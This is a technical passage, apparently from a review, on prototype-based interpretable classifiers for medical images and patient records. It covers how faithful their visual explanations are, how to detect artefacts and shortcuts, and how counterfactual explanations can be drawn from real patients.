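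After this stage a prototype is still only a list of numbers that no real patient matches exactly, so there is nothing to show a doctor. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest region from a real training image of the same class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains the embeddings of all regions in all training images of that class. The malignant prototype is now identical to the embedding of one region of one patient's scan.

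Projection can change predictions. If it moved the malignant prototype so that Maria's squared distance from it rose from 0.25 to 0.36, her probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.72. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't overturn a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the model favours the correct class by a large enough margin. But the required margin grows with the number of prototypes. For two classes with ten prototypes each, their formula requires odds of more than a million to one in favour of the correct class. The guarantee covers only extremely confident predictions, so a developer should measure accuracy again after projecting.

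The third stage keeps the prototypes fixed and adjusts the weights in the final sum. It pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning of the form "malignant because it doesn't look benign". If both reached zero in the example and the other weights stayed at 1, Maria's probability would be 0.71.

To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle around the pixels of the training image that match it most strongly. That rectangle may not show what the network responds to, so this needs separate testing. They also remove prototypes whose closest training regions come from a mixture of classes, because such prototypes usually show background.

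### Prototypes for diagnoses or for clinical signs

In the original design, each prototype stands for a class, which in medicine would usually be a diagnosis. This requires no labels beyond the diagnosis, but the radiologist has to guess what a "malignant" patch has in common with Maria's nodule. A developer can instead attach each prototype to a sign that radiologists already look for.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, did this for breast masses on mammograms. Their prototypes represent three kinds of margin: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct, and spiculated (with spiky lines radiating outwards). The network scores each kind of margin from the prototypes, then combines the three scores:

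$$\text{malignancy score}=-16\,(\text{circumscribed})-10\,(\text{indistinct})+6\,(\text{spiculated})$$

The last step converts this into a probability. A radiologist who doubts the result can check whether the network got the margin wrong. This check may be more useful than a precise probability of cancer because, as Barnett and colleagues point out, doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. A change from 5% to 95% would not alter that recommendation.

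IAIA-BL also scores a prototype's match by averaging its nine highest similarities across a grid of 196 regions, instead of keeping only the highest. This lets a prototype match several parts of a margin at once.

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, 2025) uses separate prototypes for eight attributes of a lung nodule, including its roundness, the sharpness of its margin and how spiky it is. The training data are CT scans for which up to four radiologists rated every attribute and how likely the nodule was to be malignant. For each attribute, the network produces a short list of numbers called a capsule. Every possible rating of an attribute, such as 4 out of 5 for spikiness, has its own prototypes.

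For a new nodule, the model finds the prototype closest to each capsule and uses that prototype's rating as the predicted rating for the attribute. It then calculates malignancy from the eight chosen prototypes, not from the nodule's own capsules. Two patients with the same eight nearest prototypes therefore get the same malignancy prediction, however much their scans differ otherwise. Maria's doctor would see one real nodule for each attribute and could object to the spikiness match while accepting the rest.

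Proto-Caps predicted malignancy to within one grade of the radiologists' rating, on a five-point scale, for 93.1% of nodules using single slices and 94.3% using three-dimensional scans. This is a lenient test, since a model that gave every nodule a 3 would be within one grade for all those rated 2, 3 or 4. The ratings are also radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results.

The way Proto-Caps displays its prototypes weakens its explanations. Projection in ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with a real case, but Gallée recommends keeping the learned numbers and only displaying the nearest real nodule. The doctor then sees a nodule that is close but not identical to the prototype the model used. With capsules of 16 numbers, full replacement gave 93.3% accuracy, so it seems not to reduce accuracy at that size. With capsules of 8 numbers, full replacement was less accurate, at 90.5% against 93.3%.

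*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran et al., 2025) applies the same idea to findings on chest X-rays, such as lung opacity or an enlarged heart. Its model, CSR, measures how closely regions of the X-ray match the prototypes of each finding, then predicts the disease from these similarities. The models were scored by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights each class equally. CSR scored 94.4 against ProtoPNet's 94.1 on tuberculosis X-rays, 54.6 against 41.4 on a second set of chest X-rays, and 71.5 against 38.5 on skin images. This advantage may come partly from the labels for individual findings, which ProtoPNet doesn't use.

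Restricting a model to listed signs could lower its accuracy if the list leaves out something important. Gallée tested this by adding capsules that were free to represent anything, and accuracy fell from 93.1% to between 79% and 90%. Removing all the attribute labels gave 92.4%, so the eight attributes don't seem to limit the model's accuracy on lung nodules. The result might differ for diseases with less well-established signs.

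### What expert annotation adds

Barnett and colleagues first tried a standard ProtoPNet on mammograms. Its accuracy was high, but it often relied on regions outside the mass. To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images, and the training algorithm added a penalty whenever a prototype matched something outside the marked area. The other training images had only a rectangle around the mass, so there the penalty applied to matches outside the rectangle. The algorithm also penalised any match between an annotated image and a prototype for a different kind of margin.

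They then measured what share of the most strongly matching pixels lay within the mass, and what share lay within the parts of the margin that the radiologist had marked. For IAIA-BL, the shares were 94% and 41%, compared with 51% and 24% for ProtoPNet. With both kinds of annotation, IAIA-BL's strongest matches were mostly on the mass, but often not on the exact features a radiologist would point to.

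An expert can also inspect the prototypes after training. Huy and colleagues asked a doctor to discard CSR prototypes that showed something irrelevant, and the doctor removed 14 of the 1,400. The strongest match for tuberculosis was inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 60.9% of cases before the review and 79.5% after it, while F1 fell only from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suspect that the discarded prototypes provided shortcuts, i.e. patterns that predict the label without being signs of disease. When a developer has limited access to specialists, a review like this seems to be a very good use of the specialists' time.

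Labelling clinical signs for every patient is much more expensive, but may not be necessary. When Gallée kept the attribute ratings for only 1% of the training data (190 samples), Proto-Caps still reached 92.3% accuracy for malignancy, and most attribute predictions were about as accurate as before.

### Image parts or whole patients

A prototype that represents part of an image can show where the match is. This works well for a nodule or a spiky margin, but less well when the diagnosis depends on the whole image or on information outside it. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) points out that medical records in tables lack the spatial structure of images, so it is unclear what a "part" of a patient's record would be.

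A developer can avoid the problem by making each prototype a whole patient. *ProtoMedX* (Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues, 2025) does this for bone health, using data from 4,160 patients of Britain's National Health Service. The model classifies patients as having normal bone density, osteopenia (moderately low bone density) or osteoporosis. It uses a low-dose X-ray scan of the lower spine and 11 clinical features, including age, previous fractures and smoking.

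Separate networks embed the scan and the clinical features, and a further step combines the two embeddings. The model learns six prototypes for each class and regularly replaces them with the nearest real patients. To classify someone new, it finds the three nearest prototypes and lets them vote. A prototype at distance $d_i$ has the voting weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{3}e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

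where a smaller $\tau$ gives the closest prototype a larger share. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and the distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first and third prototypes have osteoporosis and the second has osteopenia, the prediction is osteoporosis with a confidence of 76%.

This vote is easy to follow, and showing the three patients explains it completely. The confidence score needs more careful reading, because by this formula three prototypes of the same class give 100% even if all of them are far from the patient (although the paper's own example shows 91.4% for three osteoporosis prototypes). Confidence was higher on average for correct predictions (85.3%) than for errors (48.9%), but a display should still include the distances.

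ProtoMedX also flags clinical features that are unusual for the predicted class, and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present these flags as justification for the diagnosis. In their example of a patient with osteoporosis, the flagged features include a previous fracture and steroid treatment. But the calculation only measures how far the patient is from the class average. A flag means that the feature is uncommon among patients with osteoporosis, and gives no evidence that it influenced the prediction.

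Whole-patient prototypes worked much better than image parts on these scans. ProtoPNet reached 64.1% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a version of ProtoMedX that used the scan alone. This may be partly because low bone density tends to affect a large area rather than one spot, but the two models also differ in their underlying networks and training. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues acknowledge that their prototypes can't show which part of the scan matters. The task is somewhat artificial, because the scanner already measures the bone density that defines the three classes.

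### How many prototypes to use

Too few prototypes may miss unusual forms of a disease, and too many are hard to inspect. Chen and colleagues used ten per bird species. Barnett and colleagues started with five for each kind of margin and pruned them to three or four. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues chose six per class because fewer didn't cover the variety within a class and more were redundant.

Gallée varied the number directly:

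| Prototypes per attribute rating | Malignancy accuracy | Prototypes used on the test nodules | Time for one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.4% | 107 | 17 s |
| 16 | 93.1% | 311 | 37 s |
| 32 | 92.9% | 418 | 51 s |
| 64 | 93.4% | 569 | 69 s |

Accuracy hardly changed with the number of prototypes per rating. With 4 per rating, the model used 107 of the 160 available, and with 64 it used fewer than a quarter. Gallée recommends 16, since a larger set can provide a closer match for each patient. Four would be better for a doctor who wants to review every prototype before the model goes into use.

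More prototypes can improve accuracy in other models. In Huy and colleagues' experiments on tuberculosis X-rays, ProtoPNet scored 89.3 with 600 or 1,500 prototypes and 94.1 with 3,000. But fully explaining one prediction would then involve 3,000 comparisons. CSR has 1,400 prototypes and shows only the best match for each of 14 findings. This explanation is readable, but the prediction depends on all 1,400 similarities, so the doctor sees only part of the evidence.

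### Letting doctors correct the model

Because CSR's prototypes stand for findings, a doctor can correct the model while reading an X-ray. If the heart is normal, the doctor can reject "enlarged heart", and the model sets all similarities for that finding to zero. The doctor can also draw a box around an important region. In the experiments, the model then multiplied every similarity outside the box by 0.2.

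Suppose the best match for lung opacity is an artefact near the shoulder, which scores 0.8, while the real lesion scores 0.6. When the doctor draws a box around the lesion, the artefact's score drops to 0.16 and the lesion becomes the best match. In a small test, a medical student raised F1 from 94.4 to 94.7 by drawing boxes and to 95.1 by rejecting findings. The student intervened only when the model was undecided between two classes.

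A box can also make an error worse. If the model mistakes the lesion for fluid, drawing a box around it suppresses the evidence elsewhere and makes fluid look even more likely. *GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds a check for this to its own version of CSR. The doctor states which finding the box is meant to show. The model then calculates the average similarity of each finding inside the box and, before the correction takes effect, warns the doctor if another finding scores more than 0.05 higher than the stated one. For example, a doctor who drew the box for opacity would get a warning if opacity averaged 0.40 and fluid 0.52.

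Khanbayov and colleagues tested the check by assigning the wrong finding to some existing boxes. The table shows results at stricter and looser settings on two collections of chest X-rays, TBX11K (tuberculosis) and NIH ChestX-ray14 (14 findings).

| Dataset | Wrong findings caught | False alarms on correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
| TBX11K | 85.1% | 16.4% |
| TBX11K | 55.7% | 7.7% |
| TBX11K | 44.5% | 3.4% |
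| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 92.1% | 73.1% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 17.9% | 4.6% |

Khanbayov and colleagues chose the default setting, shown in the first row, using the same images on which they report its results, so those results are probably optimistic. Even at these rates, most warnings could be false. If doctors got 50 boxes in 1,000 wrong, the check would catch about 43 of them and raise about 156 false alarms. A warning means only that the doctor and the model disagree, and the doctor may be right.

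GRAPE contains a graph whose nodes are findings rather than patients. An edge records how often one finding appears in images that also show another. The graph is meant to let evidence for one finding affect how the model interprets related ones. Replacing CSR's final step with this graph-based one raised macro F1 on TBX11K from 0.728 to 0.866. On NIH ChestX-ray14, macro F1 did not improve (0.605 for CSR and 0.603 for GRAPE).

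The graph probably isn't responsible for the gain on TBX11K. Khanbayov and colleagues report that, because of how they implemented it, the graph has no effect on the outputs after training. A small ordinary network with no graph achieved about two-thirds of the gain in one training run. The gain came mostly from healthy patients and those with other illnesses, and the model was no better at recognising active tuberculosis. The gain was also measured from a low baseline, since Huy and colleagues had reported 94.4 (or 0.944) for the original CSR on TBX11K, though with a different set-up.

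#### Adding a finding without retraining

A prototype classifier normally needs retraining before it can recognise a new finding. GRAPE instead creates 100 new prototypes, starting from a text description of the finding or from random numbers. It then adjusts them using as little as one labelled image, without changing the rest of the model.

The results are weak so far. Khanbayov and colleagues removed active tuberculosis from the model, added it back, and checked how often the strongest match fell inside the outlined lesion. This happened in 3.0% of cases with no labelled images, 6.8% with one and 7.8% with twenty. On average, one image recovered 41% of the performance of full training, which was itself poor. Starting from text was not clearly better than starting from random numbers.

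Adding a finding also affected the others, even though their prototypes hadn't changed. On NIH ChestX-ray14, F1 fell by up to 6.7 points, and the finding with the highest similarity changed in 19% to 46% of the boxes for other findings. A hospital that added a finding this way would need to retest the whole classifier.

### What the prototypes cost in accuracy

A classifier that can use only an input's similarities to prototypes is more constrained than an ordinary network, so it may be somewhat less accurate. The table compares prototype classifiers with networks that have no prototypes. The two bird results are the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy among the six networks that Chen and colleagues tested.

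| Task | Measure | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, VGG-19 network | Accuracy | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Bird species, ResNet-152 network | Accuracy | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Breast mass margin (IAIA-BL) | AUROC | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Breast mass malignancy (IAIA-BL) | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Normal or abnormal chest X-ray (Proto-Caps) | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.874 |
| Bone health, scan only (ProtoMedX) | Accuracy | 87.8% | 87.5% |
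| Bone health, scan and clinical data (ProtoMedX) | Accuracy | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays (GRAPE) | Macro F1 | 0.993 | 0.866 |

Apart from GRAPE, the differences on medical data are small, and several could easily be due to chance. IAIA-BL's test set had only 78 masses, and the 95% interval for its malignancy result runs from 0.74 to 0.94. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same masses reached 0.91, but they had more information than the model. ProtoMedX's test set had about 830 patients, so the difference of 0.3 percentage points on scans alone amounts to two or three patients.

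For lung nodules, Gallée compares Proto-Caps with published results from other models. On single slices, Proto-Caps reached 93.1% accuracy, slightly above the best other model's 92.3%. On three-dimensional scans, it reached 94.3%, while one model without attribute explanations reached 96.4%, but the studies prepared their data and measured accuracy differently.

GRAPE's loss of almost 13 points is too large to dismiss, but the prototypes may not be the cause. Khanbayov and colleagues trained most of the network to recognise findings and then froze that part, so it couldn't adapt to the final diagnosis. When they let the whole network adapt, the prototype version reached 0.990, almost the same as the network without prototypes. Neither version was good at locating the disease. The strongest match for tuberculosis fell inside the outlined lesion only 11% of the time in the frozen version and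 9% in the fully adapted one.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models for electrocardiograms, and final-year medical students gave lower ratings to the prototypes of the more accurate one. A developer who chooses between prototype classifiers by accuracy alone may therefore end up with worse explanations.

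## Checking that prototypes describe the model correctly

ProtoPNet's explanations can mislead a radiologist even though the model computes its scores from prototypes. De Santi, Piparo and colleagues (2024) say in their review, *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging*, that this direct link between prototypes and prediction prevents unfaithful explanations. They are right about the arithmetic, as Maria's worked example showed, but the radiologist sees pictures rather than distances. A patch of an old scan beside a patch of Maria's can give the wrong idea of why the distance was small or which part of her scan produced it.

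### Similarities that a viewer can't see

For a prototype explanation to make sense, patches that the network scores as similar should also look similar to a person, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) used bird photographs to show that neither always holds for ProtoPNet.

The first experiment started with a photograph of a correctly classified bird whose head matched a prototype of a head. An algorithm then searched for tiny pixel changes that would weaken the match at the head and strengthen it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The altered photograph looked the same to people, and the network still named the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach best.

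They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted a success if at least one of the five moved. The success rate was 99.5% for one network and 93.0% for another. The rate for any single prototype may be lower. Training the networks on deliberately altered images cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on normal photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the second.

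Few people would have a reason to tamper with Maria's scan like this, so the second experiment is more relevant to a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed the training photographs of those species as JPEGs, which leaves marks that people barely notice. They then tested the networks on photographs with and without the same compression.

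| Network | Accuracy, compressed as in training | Accuracy, no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed species must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points to account for the whole loss. The networks had learned to use compression marks as a sign of the species, but their explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

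Like a shared scanner, shared compression could mislead Maria's doctor by bringing her nodule closer to a malignant prototype for a reason the display doesn't show. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have the same effect, but they didn't test this.

One remedy is to compress training images at random, regardless of class. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this, accuracy with and without compression differed by less than two points. The similarities became more stable, though compression still affected them somewhat. Developers can use this remedy only for artefacts they already suspect.

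### Whether the highlighted region produced the score

ProtoPNet places the box around a match by stretching its grid of similarities to the size of the image. With a seven-by-seven grid and an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The method assumes that each cell's embedding describes only that square, but convolutional layers mix in information from neighbouring areas, and by the last layer an embedding may depend on the whole image.

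In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blacked out the pixels that a highlighting method ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained. If the method is faithful, little should remain. They compared the standard method with SmoothGrads and PRP, which both trace the similarity back through the network to individual pixels. They also tested ProtoTree, a model that sends an image down a decision tree according to which prototypes it matches.

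| Highlighting method | Similarity remaining, ProtoPNet | Similarity remaining, ProtoTree | ProtoTree prototypes that seem to show background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.39 | 0.98 | 35.4% |
| SmoothGrads | 0.37 | 0.91 | 8.7% |
| PRP | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 0.77 | 0.99 | not reported |

For ProtoTree, the standard method was barely better than choosing pixels at random. It did much better for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers had cropped the photographs used for that model to the bird, so any chosen pixels were likely to fall on it.

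The last column counts prototypes whose highlighted patch had less than 5% of its area on the bird. A reviewer using the standard method would conclude that over a third of ProtoTree's prototypes were background, but with PRP the figure is one in 200. An expert review of prototypes, like the one that improved CSR, is therefore only as reliable as the method used to draw the patches.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, ran the opposite test. They left the pixels inside the box unchanged and had an algorithm alter those outside it to weaken the match as much as possible. If the box contained everything that affected the match, the similarity wouldn't change.

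For ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average. In Maria's example, a drop of that size would lower her similarity to the malignant prototype from 1.61 to 1.23 and her malignant probability from 0.80 to 0.69, even though the part of the scan her doctor had been told to look at had not changed.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem during training. They covered random rectangles in the training images. For every model except TesNet, they also added a penalty if hiding everything outside the box changed the similarities. The table shows the version of each model they judged best, with its accuracy before and after the algorithm altered the test images.

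| Model | Drop in similarity | Accuracy before and after | Drop in similarity with the fix | Accuracy before and after with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

The fix did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and it worked well for every model except ProtoPool. The penalty adds about 40% to training time. Covering rectangles adds almost none and provided much of the improvement by itself, cutting ProtoPNet's drop to 5.0%, so it seems worth trying by default. However, these are worst-case alterations to bird photographs, and ordinary variation in the background of a scan would probably have a smaller effect.

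A clear prototype can have a poor heatmap. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues show two prototypes from a ProtoPNet trained on bone scans, a clear one with a diffuse heatmap and a blurry one with a sharply focused heatmap. They conclude that a prototype's clarity doesn't correlate with the quality of its heatmap, but two examples can't establish that.

A highlight on the lesion also doesn't prove that the model used the lesion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preparation. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) uses a brain tumour dataset with a known bias that lets a model classify tumours from information outside them. It recommends reporting overlap with the lesion separately from the results of perturbation tests,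 which change the image and measure the effect. By that standard, the overlap figures for IAIA-BL and CSR are encouraging but don't establish whether those models are faithful.

### Redundant and meaningless prototypes

A display usually shows only the few best-matching prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, examined how much this leaves out. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a newer design that learns how many prototypes it needs, on four sets of photographs of cars, birds and other animals.

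In an average bird photograph, about 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active, meaning their similarity was more than a tenth of the highest similarity. PIP-Net used 858 prototypes, of which about 68 were active. The score for a single species is less complicated than ProtoPNet's figure suggests, because almost all of the final weights are zero and each species depends on about 14 prototypes on average. Still, a display of the top three or four would leave out most of those 14.

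The prototypes also lacked a stable meaning. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype stood for in one photograph, but across the test set the same prototype usually covered several parts of the bird. This was true of all three models, although PIP-Net did slightly better. A doctor who decides from one pair of images that a prototype means "spiky edge" could easily be wrong about what it means in the next patient's image.

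Chen and colleagues' method for removing background prototypes didn't help much. It removed about 108 of the 2,000, and the rest overlapped the background about as much as before. A better highlighting method is also only a partial solution. PRP, which Schlinge and colleagues used throughout, captured the relevant pixels fairly well for PIP-Net but less well for the other two models. Their models were 5 to 10 points less accurate than the originals on birds and cars, partly because they changed the training set-up, so well-tuned versions might have better prototypes.

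Redundant prototypes can make an explanation arbitrary. Suppose two malignant prototypes always have the same similarity $s$ to any scan. Weights of 1 and 0 give a total contribution of $s$, but so do weights of 3 and −2, because

$$3s-2s=s$$

The predictions are identical in both cases. In the first, the doctor sees one piece of moderate evidence. In the second, the doctor sees strong evidence both for and against cancer, from two patches that the network treats as the same.

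*Birds look like cars* (2025) found such contradictory weights in a network that its researchers had deliberately manipulated. The network identifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with image patches of cars. Its scores do come from those comparisons, so the explanation is faithful in the narrow sense, but it is useless to a person. A radiologist would find an equally arbitrary pairing of two patches of lung much harder to notice than this obvious mismatch between birds and cars.

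### Testing prototypes on nodules with known rules

Real scans rarely come with a record of exactly which features make a nodule malignant, so there is usually nothing to check a prototype against. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial nodules. Its program draws a grey, roughly oval shape, sets its roundness, spikiness, edge sharpness, size and brightness on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds or leaves out an internal structure. A fixed rule then assigns the nodule a class from 1 to 5 based on these six attributes.

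They trained Proto-Caps and a related model, HierViT, on 1,800 of these images and tested them on 500. They first checked whether the prototype chosen for each attribute had the right value. They then calculated the class from the chosen prototypes alone and checked whether it was right. An answer counted as right if it was within one grade, except for internal structure, which had to match exactly.

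| | Proto-Caps | HierViT |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness prototype | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Spikiness prototype | 91.5% | 99.8% |
| Edge sharpness prototype | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Size prototype | 86.3% | 96.0% |
| Brightness prototype | 99.5% | 100% |
| Internal structure prototype | 97.9% | 96.4% |
| Class calculated from the prototypes | 98.8% | 97.7% |

These are good results, but the one-grade allowance is lenient, as it was in the earlier tests of Proto-Caps. If all five grades were equally common, a prototype picked at random would be within one grade 52% of the time. For about one nodule in seven, Proto-Caps chose a size prototype that was at least two grades off.

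Because the program controls every attribute, Gallée and colleagues could also change one attribute and keep the rest fixed, which exposed a fault that the table doesn't show. Under their rule, an oval shape raises the class of a nodule that has no internal structure and lowers the class of a nodule that has one. The models learned the first half of this rule but not the second. A model can therefore choose a prototype with the right roundness and still use roundness wrongly when predicting the class.

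They also propose a single number, the Trust Index, to compare how well a model predicts the class and the attributes. If $P$ is the model's performance on the class and $A$ its average performance on the attributes, the index is

$$P-\frac{A}{P}$$

An index near zero is supposed to be good, and a negative one to mean that the model recognises the attributes but hasn't learned how they determine the class. With only 100 training images, Proto-Caps had a $P$ of 0.744 and an index of −0.299. But the formula would give −0.256 even if $A$ were also 0.744, so most of the negative value reflects poor overall performance. Reporting $P$ and $A$ separately would be clearer.

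Artificial nodules can't show whether a model's prototypes are right on real scans. Gallée and colleagues say that the attributes aren't medically complete and that the results don't transfer directly to real data. The tests also don't include the hidden differences in image processing that caused problems in the compression experiment, or disagreement among radiologists about the grade. Failures are probably more informative than successes in these tests, since a model that can't learn a simple rule from clean images is unlikely to learn a similar one from patients' scans.

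### Finding artefacts and removing them

Prototypes can be misleading, but they can also reveal faults that a model's accuracy does not show. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on skin photographs and X-rays in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. PIP-Net first learns prototypes from images without using their labels, then learns which prototypes count as evidence for each class. A prototype can only add to a score. If the model finds no relevant prototypes, every score stays at zero and it makes no prediction.

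In the skin dataset, half of the benign images contain a coloured patch that photographers use for calibration, and none of the malignant images do. Nauta and colleagues found 43 prototypes that often matched these patches. To check whether the model relied on the patches, the researchers pasted coloured patches into malignant images. They then set the weights of these 43 prototypes to zero and repeated the test.

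| Test images | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a real patch | 100% | 99.9% |

Disabling the prototypes almost completely fixed the fault, without retraining and with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The pasting test matters as much as the prototypes themselves because it showed directly that the patches changed the predictions, which is stronger evidence than finding prototypes that overlapped the patches.

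The same approach was less successful on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 matched only images taken from a view that emergency staff use when a patient can't move. Immobile patients are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture. When Nauta and colleagues disabled these prototypes, the model gave scores of zero to about half of the images with that view, because it had no other evidence of a fracture. Making no prediction is safer than relying on a shortcut, but it leaves the hospital without a working classifier for some of its most urgent cases.

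Prototypes also exposed errors in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which appear in X-rays from follow-up visits that the researchers had meant to exclude. Another, for abnormal bones, showed metal implants, which led the researchers to find an X-ray that contained an implant but was labelled normal.

This method works best when the artefact is visible and someone recognises it. Nauta and colleagues already knew about the coloured patches and had outlines of them. They were less certain about the most important prototype for hip fractures, which is at the joint, often slightly above the break. They suggest that it detects arthritis and bone loss, but the patch alone can't confirm this. A prototype that responded to compression marks would be even harder to notice, because it would look like ordinary anatomy.

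### A short checking procedure

A developer can combine these tests into four checks, using patients who weren't in the training data. The first two checks need only the finished model.

1. **Perturb the region.** Change what the prototype supposedly matches, e.g. smooth the spiky edge of Maria's nodule, and measure the similarity and the prediction again. Both should change clearly more than when a random region of the same size changes. Realistic edits are better than black rectangles, because the network may react to the rectangle itself.
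2. **Perturb elsewhere.** Leave the highlighted region alone and change the rest, including the noise, the compression and any markers or text. The similarity should hardly move. If it does, the score depends on something outside the box or on a property of the whole image.
3. **Swap the prototype.** Replace it with another from the same class, then with one from a different class, and run the test patients again. If neither swap changes the predictions, the prototype is redundant or has little influence. A tougher version is to retrain the model with prototypes from irrelevant images, as in the network that compared birds with cars. If accuracy stays high, it is no evidence that the original prototypes were meaningful.
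4. **Inspect the nearest training patches.** Look at the ten or twenty patches closest to the prototype, not just the one on display, and list the hospital, scanner and diagnosis for each. A mixture of unrelated features means that the prototype has no single meaning. If the patches look alike but nearly all come from one scanner, repeat the second check with that scanner's noise and image settings.

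## Using real patients to show how a prediction would change

Smoothing the edge of Maria's nodule shows how one edit affects the model's prediction, but someone has to think of the edit first. Past patients can supply the changes instead. If a patient resembles Maria but got the other prediction, the differences between them are enough to change the prediction, and every value comes from a real record.

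### The nearest patient with a different prediction

The closest training case with a different prediction is often called the nearest unlike neighbour. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) show what makes such a case useful, using a model that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving.

| | Driver | Good match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
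| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Time spent drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | Over | Under | Under |

The good match differs only in drinking time, so that difference must explain the changed prediction. With the poor match, the driver can't tell which of the four differences mattered.

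Good matches are rare. Keane and Smyth compared cases from different classes in 20 public datasets and counted a pair as good if it differed in at most two features. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of pairs were good. In the datasets on heart disease, breast cancer and thyroid disease, over 99% of pairs differed in more than four features. These counts treated any difference in a feature's value as a mismatch, but ignoring differences of up to 1% didn't help much. Still, a patient needs only one good match. If 2,000 patients have the other prediction and one pair in a thousand is good, a patient will have two good matches on average.

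The search for a contrasting case should use the model's predictions, not the recorded diagnoses. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) and *DisCERN* (2021) both define the contrasting case by its label in the data. If the model misclassifies that case, it may get the same prediction as Maria and show nothing about what would change hers. Checking the model's prediction for the case before displaying it prevents this.

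A developer can also reduce the number of differences by copying values from the contrasting case into the patient's record until the prediction changes. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) does this one value at a time. The method can favour few changes, small changes or plausible results. In the paper's tests on 40 datasets, more plausible results needed more or larger changes.

### Replacing whole series of measurements

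A hospital patient's record contains many measurements repeated over time. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) introduced CoMTE, which copies whole series from another case, called the donor. They designed it to explain faults in supercomputers, but it works on any model that takes several series and returns a probability.

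If $x$ is the patient's data and $z$ the donor's, the altered patient is

$$x'=(I-A)x+Az$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a table with a 1 on its diagonal for each series to replace and zeros everywhere else. The method looks for the $A$ that minimises

$$\big(\max(0,\;\tau-f(x'))\big)^2+\lambda\max(0,\;|A|-\delta)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the probability of the desired class, $\tau$ is the target probability, and $|A|$ is the number of series replaced. The first term penalises falling short of the target. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises replacing more than $\delta$ series.

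The basic search has five steps:

1. Choose several donors from the training data. Ates and colleagues use the cases closest to the patient that the model correctly places in the desired class.
2. Take one donor and try replacing each of the patient's series separately, running the model each time.
3. Keep the replacement that raises the desired probability most, then try each remaining series in addition to it.
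4. Stop when the probability reaches the target.
5. Repeat with the other donors and return the result with the lowest penalty.

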